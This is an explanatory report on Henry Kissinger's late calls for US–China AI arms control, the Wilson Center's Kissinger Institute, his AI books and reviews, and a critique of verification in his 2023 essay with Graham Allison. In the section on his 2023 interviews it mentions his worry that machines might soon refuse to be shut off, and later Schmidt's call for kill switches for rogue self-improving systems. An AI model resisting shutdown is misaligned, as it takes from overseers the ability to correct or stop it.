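# Henry Kissinger's late calls for US–China AI arms control, and the part played by the Wilson Center's Kissinger Institute

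## What was the Kissinger Institute, and what did it do with Kissinger's work on AI?

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was an American diplomat and scholar who directed much of United States foreign policy between 1969 and 1977. In the last years of his life, he argued that the United States and China should agree to limit the most dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI), much as the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The Kissinger Institute on China and the United States was a research programme at the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington. There is little public evidence that the institute helped to develop or spread his ideas about AI.

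### Kissinger, arms control and the two tracks

Kissinger was national security adviser from January 1969 to November 1975. He was also secretary of state from September 1973 to January 1977, according to The Economic Club of New York's *Dr. Henry Kissinger* (2023). In July 1971, when the United States had no diplomatic relations with China's communist government, he flew to Beijing in secret. The trip prepared the way for President Richard Nixon's visit, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China is impossible to contain* (2023). In the same years he negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons, often through a private channel to the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Those talks led in May 1972 to a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers on each side.

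Kissinger's record remains controversial, even among people who admired him. The day after his death, a group of Harvard scholars published *The Impact of Henry Kissinger* (O'Sullivan, Allison and colleagues, 2023). One passage lists Chile, the India–Pakistan war of 1971 and the bombing of Cambodia as his moral failures, but concludes that his successes outweighed them.

Arms control means limits, formal or tacit, that rivals accept on weapons or their use to make war less likely or less destructive. The rivals do not have to be friends or to disarm. Péczeli (2024) traces this understanding to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), in which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that arms control is compatible with deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. In their view, a country pursues both for its own security. Kissinger and Allison applied the term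 to AI in their October 2023 essay *The Path to AI Arms Control*, meaning restraints of this sort between the United States and China.

Governments negotiate such limits in official talks, known as Track I. American and Chinese envoys held Track I talks on AI behind closed doors in Geneva in May 2024, and each side then publicly complained about the other, according to AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). Track II talks are unofficial meetings of experts, who may inform their governments but cannot commit them to anything. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held Track II talks on AI and national security since October 2019, according to a Brookings event (2025). The two teams meet in neutral countries with funding from foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*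 (2024).

Kissinger's late trips to China fit neither label well. He held no office, yet President Xi Jinping received him in July 2023. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), Xi remarked that Kissinger had visited China more than 100 times. Think tanks more often host Track II talks, and an institute with Kissinger's name and good contacts in Beijing would have been well placed to host some on AI.

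### The institute and its people

Congress established the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, known as the Wilson Center, in 1968 as a memorial to President Wilson and a nonpartisan forum for the study of world affairs. Roughly a third of its operating money came from the federal budget. But its country and regional institutes relied almost entirely on private donations, endowment earnings and grants, the Center said when it announced the Kissinger Institute.

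The institute opened on 29 July 2008. China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, and Kissinger both spoke at the launch. Kissinger said the two countries "no longer have a common enemy, but a common opportunity", according to AFP's *Institute to promote US-China relations inaugurated in Washington* (2008). By "enemy" he presumably meant the Soviet Union, which had brought Washington and Beijing together in 1971. He became founding US co-chairman of the institute's council, with Xu Kuangdi, a former mayor of Shanghai, as his Chinese counterpart. The council's role was advisory, according to the Wilson Center's *Inauguration of the Kissinger Institute on China and the United States*, so Kissinger lent his name and some guidance but left the directors to run the institute.

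The institute had two directors, both of whom knew Kissinger. J. Stapleton Roy, the son of American missionaries in China and US ambassador in Beijing from 1991 to 1995, served until August 2013. He was also at one time vice chairman of Kissinger Associates, Kissinger's consulting firm. Robert Daly took over on 26 August 2013, and Roy stayed on as senior adviser (Wilson Center 2013). Daly had started out as a diplomat in Beijing and later worked in Chinese television, where he helped produce a Chinese *Sesame Street*. He had also interpreted for Kissinger, among others.

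The clearest account of the institute's work under Daly is a description that the Wilson Center put online in about 2016. The institute's stated mission was to keep "informed engagement" at the centre of US–China relations. Its programmes covered how China sees itself, what the two countries assume about each other, and how each views its part in shaping world order. The staff held lectures and conferences in Mandarin, which few American think tanks did. They were also surveying elite and popular opinion in both countries with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a Chinese military think tank. The institute had no programme on AI. Few institutes of its kind would have had one in 2016, so the gap means little by itself, but it does show that the staff's expertise was in history, culture and perceptions, with little in weapons or technology.

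The institute's mission statement was later revised to drop the word "engagement", and the revision added nothing about technology. The newer wording, on the Wilson Center's *Kissinger Institute on China and the United States*, gives the aim as a China policy that "serves American long-term interests" and rests on an understanding of history and culture.

Other organizations are named after Kissinger, and readers can easily mistake their work for the institute's. The best known is the Henry A. Kissinger Center for Global Affairs at Johns Hopkins University, which is also in Washington but is separate from the Wilson Center.

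### The record on his late work

Kissinger turned 100 on 27 May 2023, and the Wilson Center published a message of a few sentences for the occasion. The Center said it admired his diplomacy and was proud that its programme on US–China relations bore his name. The message did not mention AI, which is unsurprising for a birthday greeting.

Kissinger's trip to Beijing in July was a more obvious occasion for comment. Daly often recorded short videos on such events, including one for the Wilson Center about President Joe Biden calling Xi a "dictator" and another explaining a Chinese government white paper. A web search returns nothing by him on Kissinger's visit. Roy's public remarks from that summer still need checking.

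Kissinger died on 29 November 2023. The Wilson Center wrote its statement on his death with the institute. It credited him as an architect of the relationship with China and recalled his warning that the two powers stood in the foothills of a new cold war. It also noted that even in his hundredth year he had travelled to China to keep relations from "spinning out of control". It recommended *Diplomacy*, *On China* and *World Order* to new readers and said that his writing had inspired the institute's work. The statement did not mention AI or *The Age of AI*, his 2021 book with two co-authors.

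This is the most revealing item in the record because it is where the institute set out what it valued in Kissinger. The omission doesn't imply a snub, since the list also leaves out *Leadership*, his 2022 book, which is about statesmen rather than AI. The list stops at 2014 and contains the books a China specialist would be most likely to own.

On 1 December 2023 Daly hosted an hour-long online discussion between Roy and Winston Lord, who as a young aide had worked on the secret 1971 trip and was later ambassador to China. The event notice, the Wilson Center's *Remembering Henry Kissinger* (2023), covers the two men's careers and does not mention AI. No recording or transcript could be found online, so what they said is unknown. AI could easily have come up, since Kissinger's essay with Allison was then seven weeks old and Lord and Roy had both known him for decades.

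Before that, the institute's interest in Kissinger had been in his past. At the Wilson Center's *Kissinger on Kissinger* event, Lord and Roy discussed a book of Lord's interviews with Kissinger about his diplomacy in the Nixon years. In the Wilson Center video *Kissinger Biography Separates Man From Myth*, Daly and the historian Thomas Schwartz discussed Schwartz's political biography of Kissinger. Both books came out before *The Age of AI*.

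Web searches found no event, video or article by the institute on *The Age of AI*, the 2023 essay, US–China talks about AI, or *Genesis*, the book on AI that appeared a year after Kissinger's death. The closest match is a panel on computer chips that the institute hosted with two other Wilson Center programmes on 12 December 2022. The panel, *The Outlook for Strategic Competition in the Semiconductor Industry*, covered the American supply chain and the new US export controls, which were meant to slow China's chip industry. Neither Daly nor Roy was among the listed speakers. Export controls are relevant to AI because advanced systems need advanced chips, but the United States imposed these controls on China, and Kissinger wanted limits that both countries would accept.

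A conference that the institute co-hosted in June 2024 had a similar slant. The Wilson Center's *Wilson China Fellowship Conference 2024* (2024) lists "critical and emerging technologies" first among the matters on which Washington and Beijing are at odds, and says they must cooperate on climate change, pandemics and the risk of military conflict. Kissinger would have counted AI as both a source of conflict and a matter for cooperation.

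Other programmes at the Wilson Center did work on AI. On 14 September 2021 its Asia Program and its Science and Technology Innovation Program held a public session with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence. The commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose book with Kissinger came out less than two months later. The session seems to be the closest the centre came to Kissinger's circle on AI, and the Kissinger Institute did not co-host it. The advertised theme was how the United States could work on AI with its allies, particularly in the Indo-Pacific, and did not include talks with China.

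Later items follow the same division of labour. Early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the American industry with a cheap and capable model, the centre turned to Kellee Wicker, director of the Science and Technology Innovation Program, for the podcast *Is the US Losing the AI Race?*. In February 2025 the head of another programme, the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition, gave a speech in Paris titled *Preserving the Ideals of the Enlightenment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kennedy, 2025). Perhaps by coincidence, the title is close to a theme of Kissinger's, whose first essay on AI, in 2018, was called "How the Enlightenment Ends".

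The lack of any record that the Kissinger Institute took up Kissinger's work on AI is probably some evidence that it did not, but it is not proof. Other think tanks' events on this work are easy to find. Kissinger and Schmidt spoke about their book at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), and the Center for Strategic and International Studies hosted a launch for *Genesis*. A sustained project at the Kissinger Institute would very likely have left similar records. A single panel might not have, and the institute also gave private briefings, which leave no public record. Kissinger may also have spoken about AI in his own appearances at the centre. Daly lists technology competition among his subjects and leads several international dialogues, according to the University of Maryland, where he now works. The most likely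 explanation is that the centre's technology programme handled AI while the China specialists continued to work on China.

### The cuts of 2025

The institute had little time to do anything with *Genesis*, which appeared in November 2024. In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that reduced the Wilson Center to the minimum the law requires. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, arrived at the centre within weeks, and its president, Mark Green, resigned on 1 April. Bravender (2025) reported in *Inside Trump’s takedown of a prominent DC think tank* that the centre's new leaders placed most employees, about 130 people, on administrative leave, sent termination notices to its fellows and cancelled planned events.

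A much smaller centre survived under a new chief executive, Natasha Jacome. By September 2025 it was "a shell of its former self" (Bravender, 2025, *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*). It has continued to publish, and by November 2026 its website carried articles on robotics in China, chips, and world models, which are AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change.

The Kennan Institute, the Wilson Center's programme on Russia and its oldest part, became an independent non-profit in November 2025 and took its remaining endowment with it. The Kissinger Institute does not seem to have made a similar move. No announcement of its formal closure could be found, and the centre's website still describes it. But the centre's page on Robert Daly now lists him as the institute's former director, with no sign of a successor. The last items listed there under his name concern tariffs,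 trade and strategic competition, and none has AI in its title.

Daly moved to the University of Maryland, where he is founding director of its Program on China and the United States. He is also a senior fellow at the Asia Society, according to ChinaFile's *Robert Daly*. Some of the Wilson Center's work seems to have moved with him. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which paid for the center's fellowship for young China scholars, now supports a similar one at Maryland.

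## What did Kissinger say about AI in his last books and speeches?

Kissinger first wrote about AI as a historian, worried that machines would soon give people answers nobody could explain. By the end of his life, he spoke about AI mainly as a source of danger between the United States and China. The later worry grew out of the earlier one, because a rival would find it hard to predict or bargain over a weapon whose behaviour nobody can explain.

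### From knowledge to war

Kissinger became interested in AI by accident. He later told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was trying to avoid a session on AI at a conference in about 2015 when Eric Schmidt, whom he did not know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The speaker described a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Kissinger knew little about computing, so he organised informal discussions with people in technology and the humanities. He published his thoughts in The Atlantic in June 2018.

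In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger worried that an AI system might misread its instructions because it lacks context. His example was Tay, a chatbot that talked like a 19-year-old girl and soon made racist remarks. He also feared that AI would change human thought and values. People had played Go partly to learn strategies for the rest of life, whereas the machine played only to win. The most difficult question, he wrote, was what happens when AI reaches good results but cannot explain them. Since the Enlightenment, the seventeenth- and eighteenth-century movement that made reason the test of knowledge, people had expected to be able to explain what they knew. Kissinger asked what would become of a society that no longer could. His main practical proposal was a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

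The essay does not discuss arms control or name China. Kissinger complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition, but a year later he was writing about security himself.

In August 2019, Kissinger published the essay *The Metamorphosis* in The Atlantic with Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His co-authors probably corrected him on one point. In 2018 he had written that AI "establishes its own objectives", but the three wrote that it has no independent intent or goals. They also added a passage on strategy. Arms control had depended on each side disclosing what it had. If an AI system devises a weapon or tactic in secret, the rival's ignorance is an advantage, which a government gives up if it reveals the weapon in negotiations. Kissinger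 returned to this problem in much of what he later said about AI and weapons.

The three also called the AI revolution "unstoppable". Kissinger had made the same point that April in the Bush Center's *Henry Kissinger on Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism, and Hope* (2019). He said nobody could abolish AI any longer, so people should deal with the specific dangers.

In November 2019 Kissinger attended the New Economy Forum in Beijing and asked to join its session on AI. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, took part with Schmidt and describes her exchange with Kissinger in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. She asked whether the two countries would work together on the technology or use it to harm each other. Kissinger replied that the fundamental challenge was whether the two countries were entering a truly adversarial relationship, and warned that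 if they diverged they would compete across the world. Fu wrote this years later, in an article that also defends Beijing's AI policy, but her account fits what he was saying elsewhere. He was evidently raising AI with Chinese officials and scholars two years before his first book on it.

### The argument of *The Age of AI*

*The Age of AI* (2021), by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, starts from the claim that human reason is losing its privileged place. In a companion essay in The Wall Street Journal, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, the three wrote that people had treated reason as their main way of understanding the world for 300 years. They argued that AI was now discovering things faster than people could, sometimes in ways people did not understand. They recommended a "middle course" between deferring to AI and resisting it.

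One of the book's main examples is halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers discovered with AI in 2020. Many bacteria resist existing antibiotics, so the researchers wanted a compound that would kill bacteria and be unlike the drugs already in use. Finding one by traditional experiment would have cost too much. Schmidt said at the book's launch at the Council on Foreign Relations on 20 December 2021 that the search covered about 100 million compounds. One neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, proposed candidates, and another graded them by how far they differed from known antibiotics. The resulting drug appears to work well. Kissinger added that the scientists "didn't know why". Although they could describe the search, they could not have found the drug without the machine.

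Nobody fully understands halicin, but that is tolerable in a drug because a laboratory can test whether it kills bacteria and whether it is toxic. A general who receives an equally unexplained recommendation in a crisis has no such test. At the launch, Schmidt gave his own example of a computer that correctly calculates that winning a war requires letting the enemy sink an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people aboard. He thought a human commander would almost certainly refuse and a computer would not. He may have overstated commanders' reluctance, since some have knowingly accepted losses on that scale. But his example raises a different problem from halicin's, because most people would find the carrier plan unacceptable even though it is easy to understand.

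The book's argument about war starts from why deterrence worked during the Cold War, when each side could estimate what weapons the other had and guess how it would behave. Missiles and bombers are large, so negotiators could count them. AI software can run on any networked computer, as Fu notes in summarising the book, and leaves few of the traces that a weapons factory does. Attackers can also use untraceable addresses, a point Gardels draws from the book in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*. A government might then not know whom to retaliate against, which would make its threat to retaliate useless as a deterrent.

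AI also makes behaviour harder to predict. A pilot or a general usually acts within a framework that enemy officers recognise, so they can signal to him or try to deceive him. They may be unable to understand an AI system's choices, and its owners may understand them little better. The Gizmodo article *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes the book's warning that a weapon's own makers "may not know exactly how powerful it is". If so, the other side could not learn everything it needs to know even from honest disclosure.

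Speed makes these dangers worse, according to an essay for the Hoover Institution that restates Kissinger's analysis. A country can let humans override its AI systems, but this slows its response, which is dangerous if the enemy's systems run at machine speed. Each side therefore has a reason to hand more decisions to AI, because it expects the other to do the same. In a crisis, each might also feel pressure to strike first.

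The book proposes that leaders of rival states speak regularly and compare their military doctrines, so that each knows the other's red lines. Nuclear powers would check that nobody can hack their command and early-warning systems, and the leading AI powers would stop dangerous technology from spreading to others, by force if necessary. Above all, the book calls for adversaries to agree on ways to allow more time for decisions in a crisis, with people making any choice that cannot be reversed. Much of this is Cold War practice with AI added, and a government could do some of it alone, such as reviewing its early-warning systems.

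However, they oppose a unilateral halt. They argue that if the United States and its allies stopped work on AI weapons, the result would be "a less balanced world" in which less accountable governments developed the strongest weapons. Gizmodo's article *The US and China Are Gearing Up for an AI Cold War* took this to mean that they "completely disagree" with campaigners against autonomous weapons. That reads too much into the passage, because a treaty that also bound China would not be a unilateral halt, and the quoted words don't rule one out.

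### Speeches and interviews, 2021 to 2023

Kissinger had put the case for limits more simply in the spring of 2021, in an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt. He said both sides might in theory win a high-tech conflict, but they should choose not to try and should "limit it by some kind of understanding". Zheng reports in *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict* that he also said America must keep performing at a high level in AI and always have an adequate defence. He had likewise combined military strength with negotiation in his approach to the Soviet Union.

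He was less sure how to begin. At the December 2021 launch, the moderator asked whether China's leaders were open to such talks, and he answered, "I don't know." He also said that warning an adversary about a danger may teach it something it has not yet developed, a difficulty his admirers tend to leave out. He said his deepest concern was still that people would leave the final thinking to machines.

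He sounded more urgent on 16 November 2022 when, aged 99, he spoke by video to a forum at Washington National Cathedral and called AI the new frontier of arms control. Without limits, he said, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe". He suggested that President Biden could tell Xi that the two of them could destroy the world by their decisions on AI in war, that neither could gain a unilateral advantage, and that they should therefore agree not to fight a high-tech war against each other. Under his proposal, each government would then set up a small institution to inform its leader about the dangers, and the two institutions might communicate with each other.

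Ignatius reported the speech in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* and pointed to an obstacle. China had long resisted nuclear arms control, and American officials believed it would discuss limits only once it had caught up with the United States and Russia. Kissinger's script depends on Xi already accepting that neither side can get ahead, which he has less reason to do if he thinks China is behind but catching up.

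In February 2023 he returned to the subject of knowledge in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a Wall Street Journal essay written with Schmidt and Huttenlocher. When they asked the chatbot for six references on Kissinger's views of technology, it listed plausible articles, nearly all of them invented. They put the cost of training the biggest models above $1 billion and expected a few superpowers to control the most effective machines, at least until older models became cheap. This fits poorly with the book's picture of weapons that anyone with a computer might develop, but it helps the case for an arms control agreement, since for a time only a few governments would need to take part.

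Three months later he told The Economist that the United States and China were in a "classic pre-World War I situation", in which neither side had much room for political concessions and any disturbance could lead to catastrophe. He thought they had five to ten years to find a way to live together, according to Re: Russia (2023). He also thought machines might soon be able to refuse to be shut off, though he deferred on this to scientists who "know more than I do".

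Kissinger qualified the comparison with 1914. Bove (2023), who reported the interview for Fortune, quotes him as saying that such powers would once have been bound to fight, but that "mutually assured destruction and artificial intelligence" had changed matters. Here he presents AI, like nuclear weapons, as a reason to avoid war. Yet mutually assured destruction restrains governments because they know roughly what a war would do to them, and *The Age of AI* argues that with AI they will not know. Kissinger and his co-authors had asked in 2019 whether such ignorance might make leaders cautious or tempt them to strike first, and he never settled the question. In October 2023, he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, turned the general warning into proposals.

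### *Genesis* and the surviving co-authors

Kissinger was working on a second AI book, *Genesis*, when he died. Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former senior executive at Microsoft, finished it at his dying request, according to The Washington Times (2024). It appeared in November 2024 with a foreword by the historian Niall Ferguson. *Genesis* covers more subjects than *The Age of AI*, with chapters on politics, security, prosperity, science and finally strategy.

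On rivalry between states, it goes beyond the call for leaders to talk. According to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), the co-authors argue that Washington now needs a negotiating process with Beijing over AI, just as the nuclear danger made it essential to keep negotiating with Moscow.

The co-authors warn that AI has begun to outpace human abilities, and that people might have to consider altering their own biology so that machines do not leave them inferior or wipe them out. The more familiar course is alignment, which means building AI systems so that what they do serves human aims. In a conversation with Allison about the book at Harvard on 18 November 2024, Schmidt called for strict human control over systems that can improve themselves, "kill switches" for rogue ones, and a stop to development at the point where "we don't know what they are doing".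 Both men thought Washington and Beijing could agree on human control of self-improving systems and of weapons. There is some logic to this, as neither government gains from a system it cannot control.

Schmidt also described AI that evening as a race in which a lead of a few months can grow. Allison warned that a country that feared falling behind permanently might attack first. Schmidt's view of the race is hard to reconcile with what Kissinger wanted Biden to tell Xi, that a unilateral advantage is impossible. If a small lead does grow, each side has a strong reason to move faster, and the case for restraint has to rest on the danger of the race itself. At the 2021 launch, Schmidt had already said that if machines came to out-think people, the United States would want to get there first.

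Schmidt's timetable has also shortened. In 2021 he expected computers to begin setting their own objectives in about fifteen years. On 2 December 2025, at another Harvard forum with Allison, he thought AI systems might begin improving themselves within a few years, according to Alma Mater's *Kissinger and the Future of AI*. Allison recalled there that Kissinger had seen AI as a "somewhat analogous problem" to nuclear weapons, a more careful claim than most headlines attributed to him. "We do not have a theory of deterrence going forward," Schmidt said at an event that Jaworek reported for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

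### What reviewers made of the books

The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) found *The Age of AI* "fascinating". Glenn's *Book Review* (2023), for the US Army War College, recommended it as a short and effective primer but warned that readers who knew the field would find little new. Publishers Weekly's *The Age of A.I* (2021) called it "stolid and unimaginative", though thought-provoking on geopolitics. Kevin Roose, who wondered in *A Robot Wrote this Book Review* whether an AI program could finish the review for him, thought the book "fairly forgettable".

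The more serious complaint was that the book lacks detail. Sutherlin (2023), in *The Age of AI*, a review for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, noted that the co-authors want governments, universities and companies to set limits, and asked, "How?" In their defence, they wrote for policymakers and do give some answers on nuclear safety. A government can protect its warning systems without knowing anything about its rival's software. The co-authors say much less about how to limit AI itself, and Sutherlin's criticism is right on that point.

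Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Kissinger's scepticism of 2018 had vanished. He objected that the book treats the spread of unexplainable AI as inevitable when governments were already writing rules to make it accountable. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, a hostile review for The Nation, Henwood (2021) thought the scepticism had mostly but not entirely gone, since Kissinger's gloom still breaks through in places. The demand for human control of weapons is also hard to reconcile with simple surrender to machines. Rotenberg's point is stronger on everyday uses such as credit and hiring, where he found the co-authors too ready to play down bias.

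Henwood also objected that the co-authors had believed the industry's hype, and that AI's great benefits were always said to be just about to arrive. AI systems released over the next few years made that criticism out of date. He also noted that Schmidt still owned about 1 per cent of Google's stock. Gizmodo Australia connected the book's position on weapons to Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which wanted closer ties between the armed forces and private industry. Schmidt's financial interest in the subject has since grown, because he has backed military drone ventures for Ukraine, including White Stork and Swift Beat, as Gardels reports in *AI & Drones*. That interest does not make the book's argument wrong, and limits on automatic weapons could cost a drone maker money. But the case against a unilateral halt suits his business, so readers have reason to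 examine that part more closely.

Kissinger mainly took from the Cold War the habit of talking to an enemy, so the charge that he used a cold-war frame is weaker than it looks. Gizmodo joked that "old habits truly die hard" when he cast China in the Soviet role. Fu had every reason to resent the comparison, but she welcomed the call for dialogue and blamed Washington for ignoring it. She criticized the book for drawing almost wholly on Western thought and history and for paying little attention to what AI will do to developing countries. That criticism is fair, and the best answer to it is that the co-authors were writing about the two countries with the most advanced AI.

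Hostile reviews of *Genesis* are harder to find. EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* is by a reviewer who had mixed feelings about Kissinger because of Vietnam, and who tried the book after watching Schmidt's many videos. Doubts about Schmidt's influence apply more strongly to *Genesis*, since he helped finish it after Kissinger could no longer object. On China, at least, the book's argument for negotiation matches what Kissinger himself had said at the cathedral two years earlier.

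## What did Kissinger and Allison propose in 2023, and does their argument hold?

Kissinger made his fullest case for AI arms control in an article with Graham Allison, published in Foreign Affairs on 13 October 2023. They gave good reasons for the United States and China to talk about AI. Their case for limits is weaker, because they did not name a limit that both countries should accept or explain how either would check that the other was keeping it.

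### The argument

Kissinger and Allison begin with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to defeat each other and still found interests in common. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb or terrorists to steal one from the other's arsenal, so they told each other how they guarded their weapons. They also agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own people from fallout.

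The reasons for restraint grew with the arsenals. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Neither side could attack without being destroyed itself, and neither could find a way to change that. Strategists came to call this condition mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences followed from this logic, because a country that believed it could block retaliation might be tempted to attack, and its rival, fearing this, might attack first.

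The next premise is that AI may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison ask whether AI could help a small group make a virus that kills as many people as a great-power war, or whether it could undermine nuclear deterrence. They admit that nobody can answer with confidence. A year later, Allison wrote in *National Insecurity of AI* (2024) that "no one knows" how likely the risks are or what to do about them. Kennedy could put a number on the risk of war in 1962, but neither government can do that for AI. This uncertainty is a good reason for them to compare what they know, but a poor basis for a treaty in which each would give up something definite.

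AI also has no clear counterpart to MAD. Once both superpowers could destroy each other, extra warheads gained them little, but Schmidt argued that a small lead in AI may grow. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* treats this possibility as a central problem for national security. This difference from MAD weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because the superpowers found some of their common interests before MAD, while each was still trying to get ahead.

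The essay's last premise is that in 2023 only the United States and China had the people, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models, so the two had a "narrow window" in which to agree on guidelines. Having so few parties helps. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than a century of attempts to limit weapons and found that agreements were easier when fewer countries had to join. They also found that limits work best when the rule is clear, when each side can check on the other, and when the weapon has little military value. An American–Chinese agreement on AI would do badly on most of these other conditions. Lamberth and Scharre still think some narrow limits are possible. For example, countries could agree on how uncrewed warships should behave near other vessels, since a rival can see what a ship does without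 inspecting its software.

Kissinger and Allison concede that AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways. Private companies lead its development, and they compete so hard that they are likely to neglect the national interest. AI is digital and therefore hard to count, as *The Age of AI* had already argued. It is also advancing too fast for the decades of negotiation that nuclear arms control took. They wanted restraints in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years. The difficulty of counting AI weakens their case most, because they also write that nuclear limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing.

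### The proposals

Most of the early steps the essay proposes are domestic. Companies and research groups that develop new models, and companies with the computing power to train them, would each set up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of their work. The president and Congress would create a national commission of nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including continuous assessment of the computing power needed to train models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, and a requirement that companies test new models for extreme risks before release.

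Biden and Xi would meanwhile talk privately, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. The two leaders would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts, modelled on Track II talks but more official than most because two presidents had set it up. Formal negotiations would come later, at first among the countries with advanced AI programmes. They would aim to create an international framework and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

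Nothing on this list limits what either country may build. One advantage of this modest approach is that two presidents can talk without inspectors. But the essay's title refers to arms control, and each country would need some way to check on the other for that.

### Counting launchers and testing models

The 1972 freeze on missile launchers was to run for five years. Each side used satellites to check for violations and promised not to interfere with the other's checks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022). Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that researchers had worked hard to find ways to check compliance without access to the other side's territory.

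The negotiators also made the job easier by counting launchers, because satellites could see them much more easily than warheads. This left both sides free to put several warheads on each missile, which the United States was already doing. Lamberth and Scharre find the same choice in several Cold War treaties, which limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily verify what a particular missile carried.

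Now suppose that the United States and China turned one of the essay's domestic safeguards into a rule between them, so that each had to test every model above a set size before releasing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what an inspecting country would have to establish:

- The model came from the training that its developer declared.
- The test results are genuine and belong to that model.
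- The known data centres did no undeclared work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

Satellites would help mainly to find hidden data centres. For other checks, Baker and colleagues suggest security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. They also suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. They think states could eventually verify such a rule by combining these methods. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin fairly soon, but their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

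Hidden data centres are also harder to find than silos. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by its large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. They could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a government was deliberately hiding.

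The task would also grow harder each year, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Lamberth and Scharre write that this requirement halved every nine months for image recognition between 2012 and 2021. If the same rate held for dangerous models, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 600 in three years, and satellites would probably miss a site of that size.

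A country can also change software as soon as the inspectors leave, which it cannot do with a silo. The word "release" leaves another large gap. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and first gave it to more than 50 large organisations rather than to the public (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). A government could likewise use an untested model in its own agencies without ever releasing it. A serious rule would have to cover use as well, which is even harder to observe.

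Chips are probably the best thing to count. They are physical objects, few companies can make the advanced ones, and Lamberth and Scharre consider computing hardware an especially valuable point of control. Counting chips would not reveal what anyone was running on them, but the launcher count of 1972 did not reveal the number of warheads either, and the US and Soviet governments still found it worth having. Kissinger and Allison come close to this idea when they ask for continuous assessment of computing power, but they treat it as a domestic matter.

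### Sovereignty and the biological weapons precedent

Kissinger and Allison reject three plans more ambitious than their own: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for a global body to control it. They argue that each would require the leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They cite the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have handed its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. The objection applies much better to a global authority than to a pause. Two governments that agree to pause AI development for six months give up no more sovereignty than the superpowers did when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

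It is also unclear how Kissinger and Allison's objection to Marcus fits with their own proposal for an agency like the IAEA, because they do not say whether its inspectors could enter American and Chinese laboratories. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals outside its control. An AI agency on that pattern would respect American and Chinese sovereignty but do little about the rivalry between the two countries. If its inspectors could enter American and Chinese laboratories, the objection to Marcus would apply to Kissinger and Allison's proposal too.

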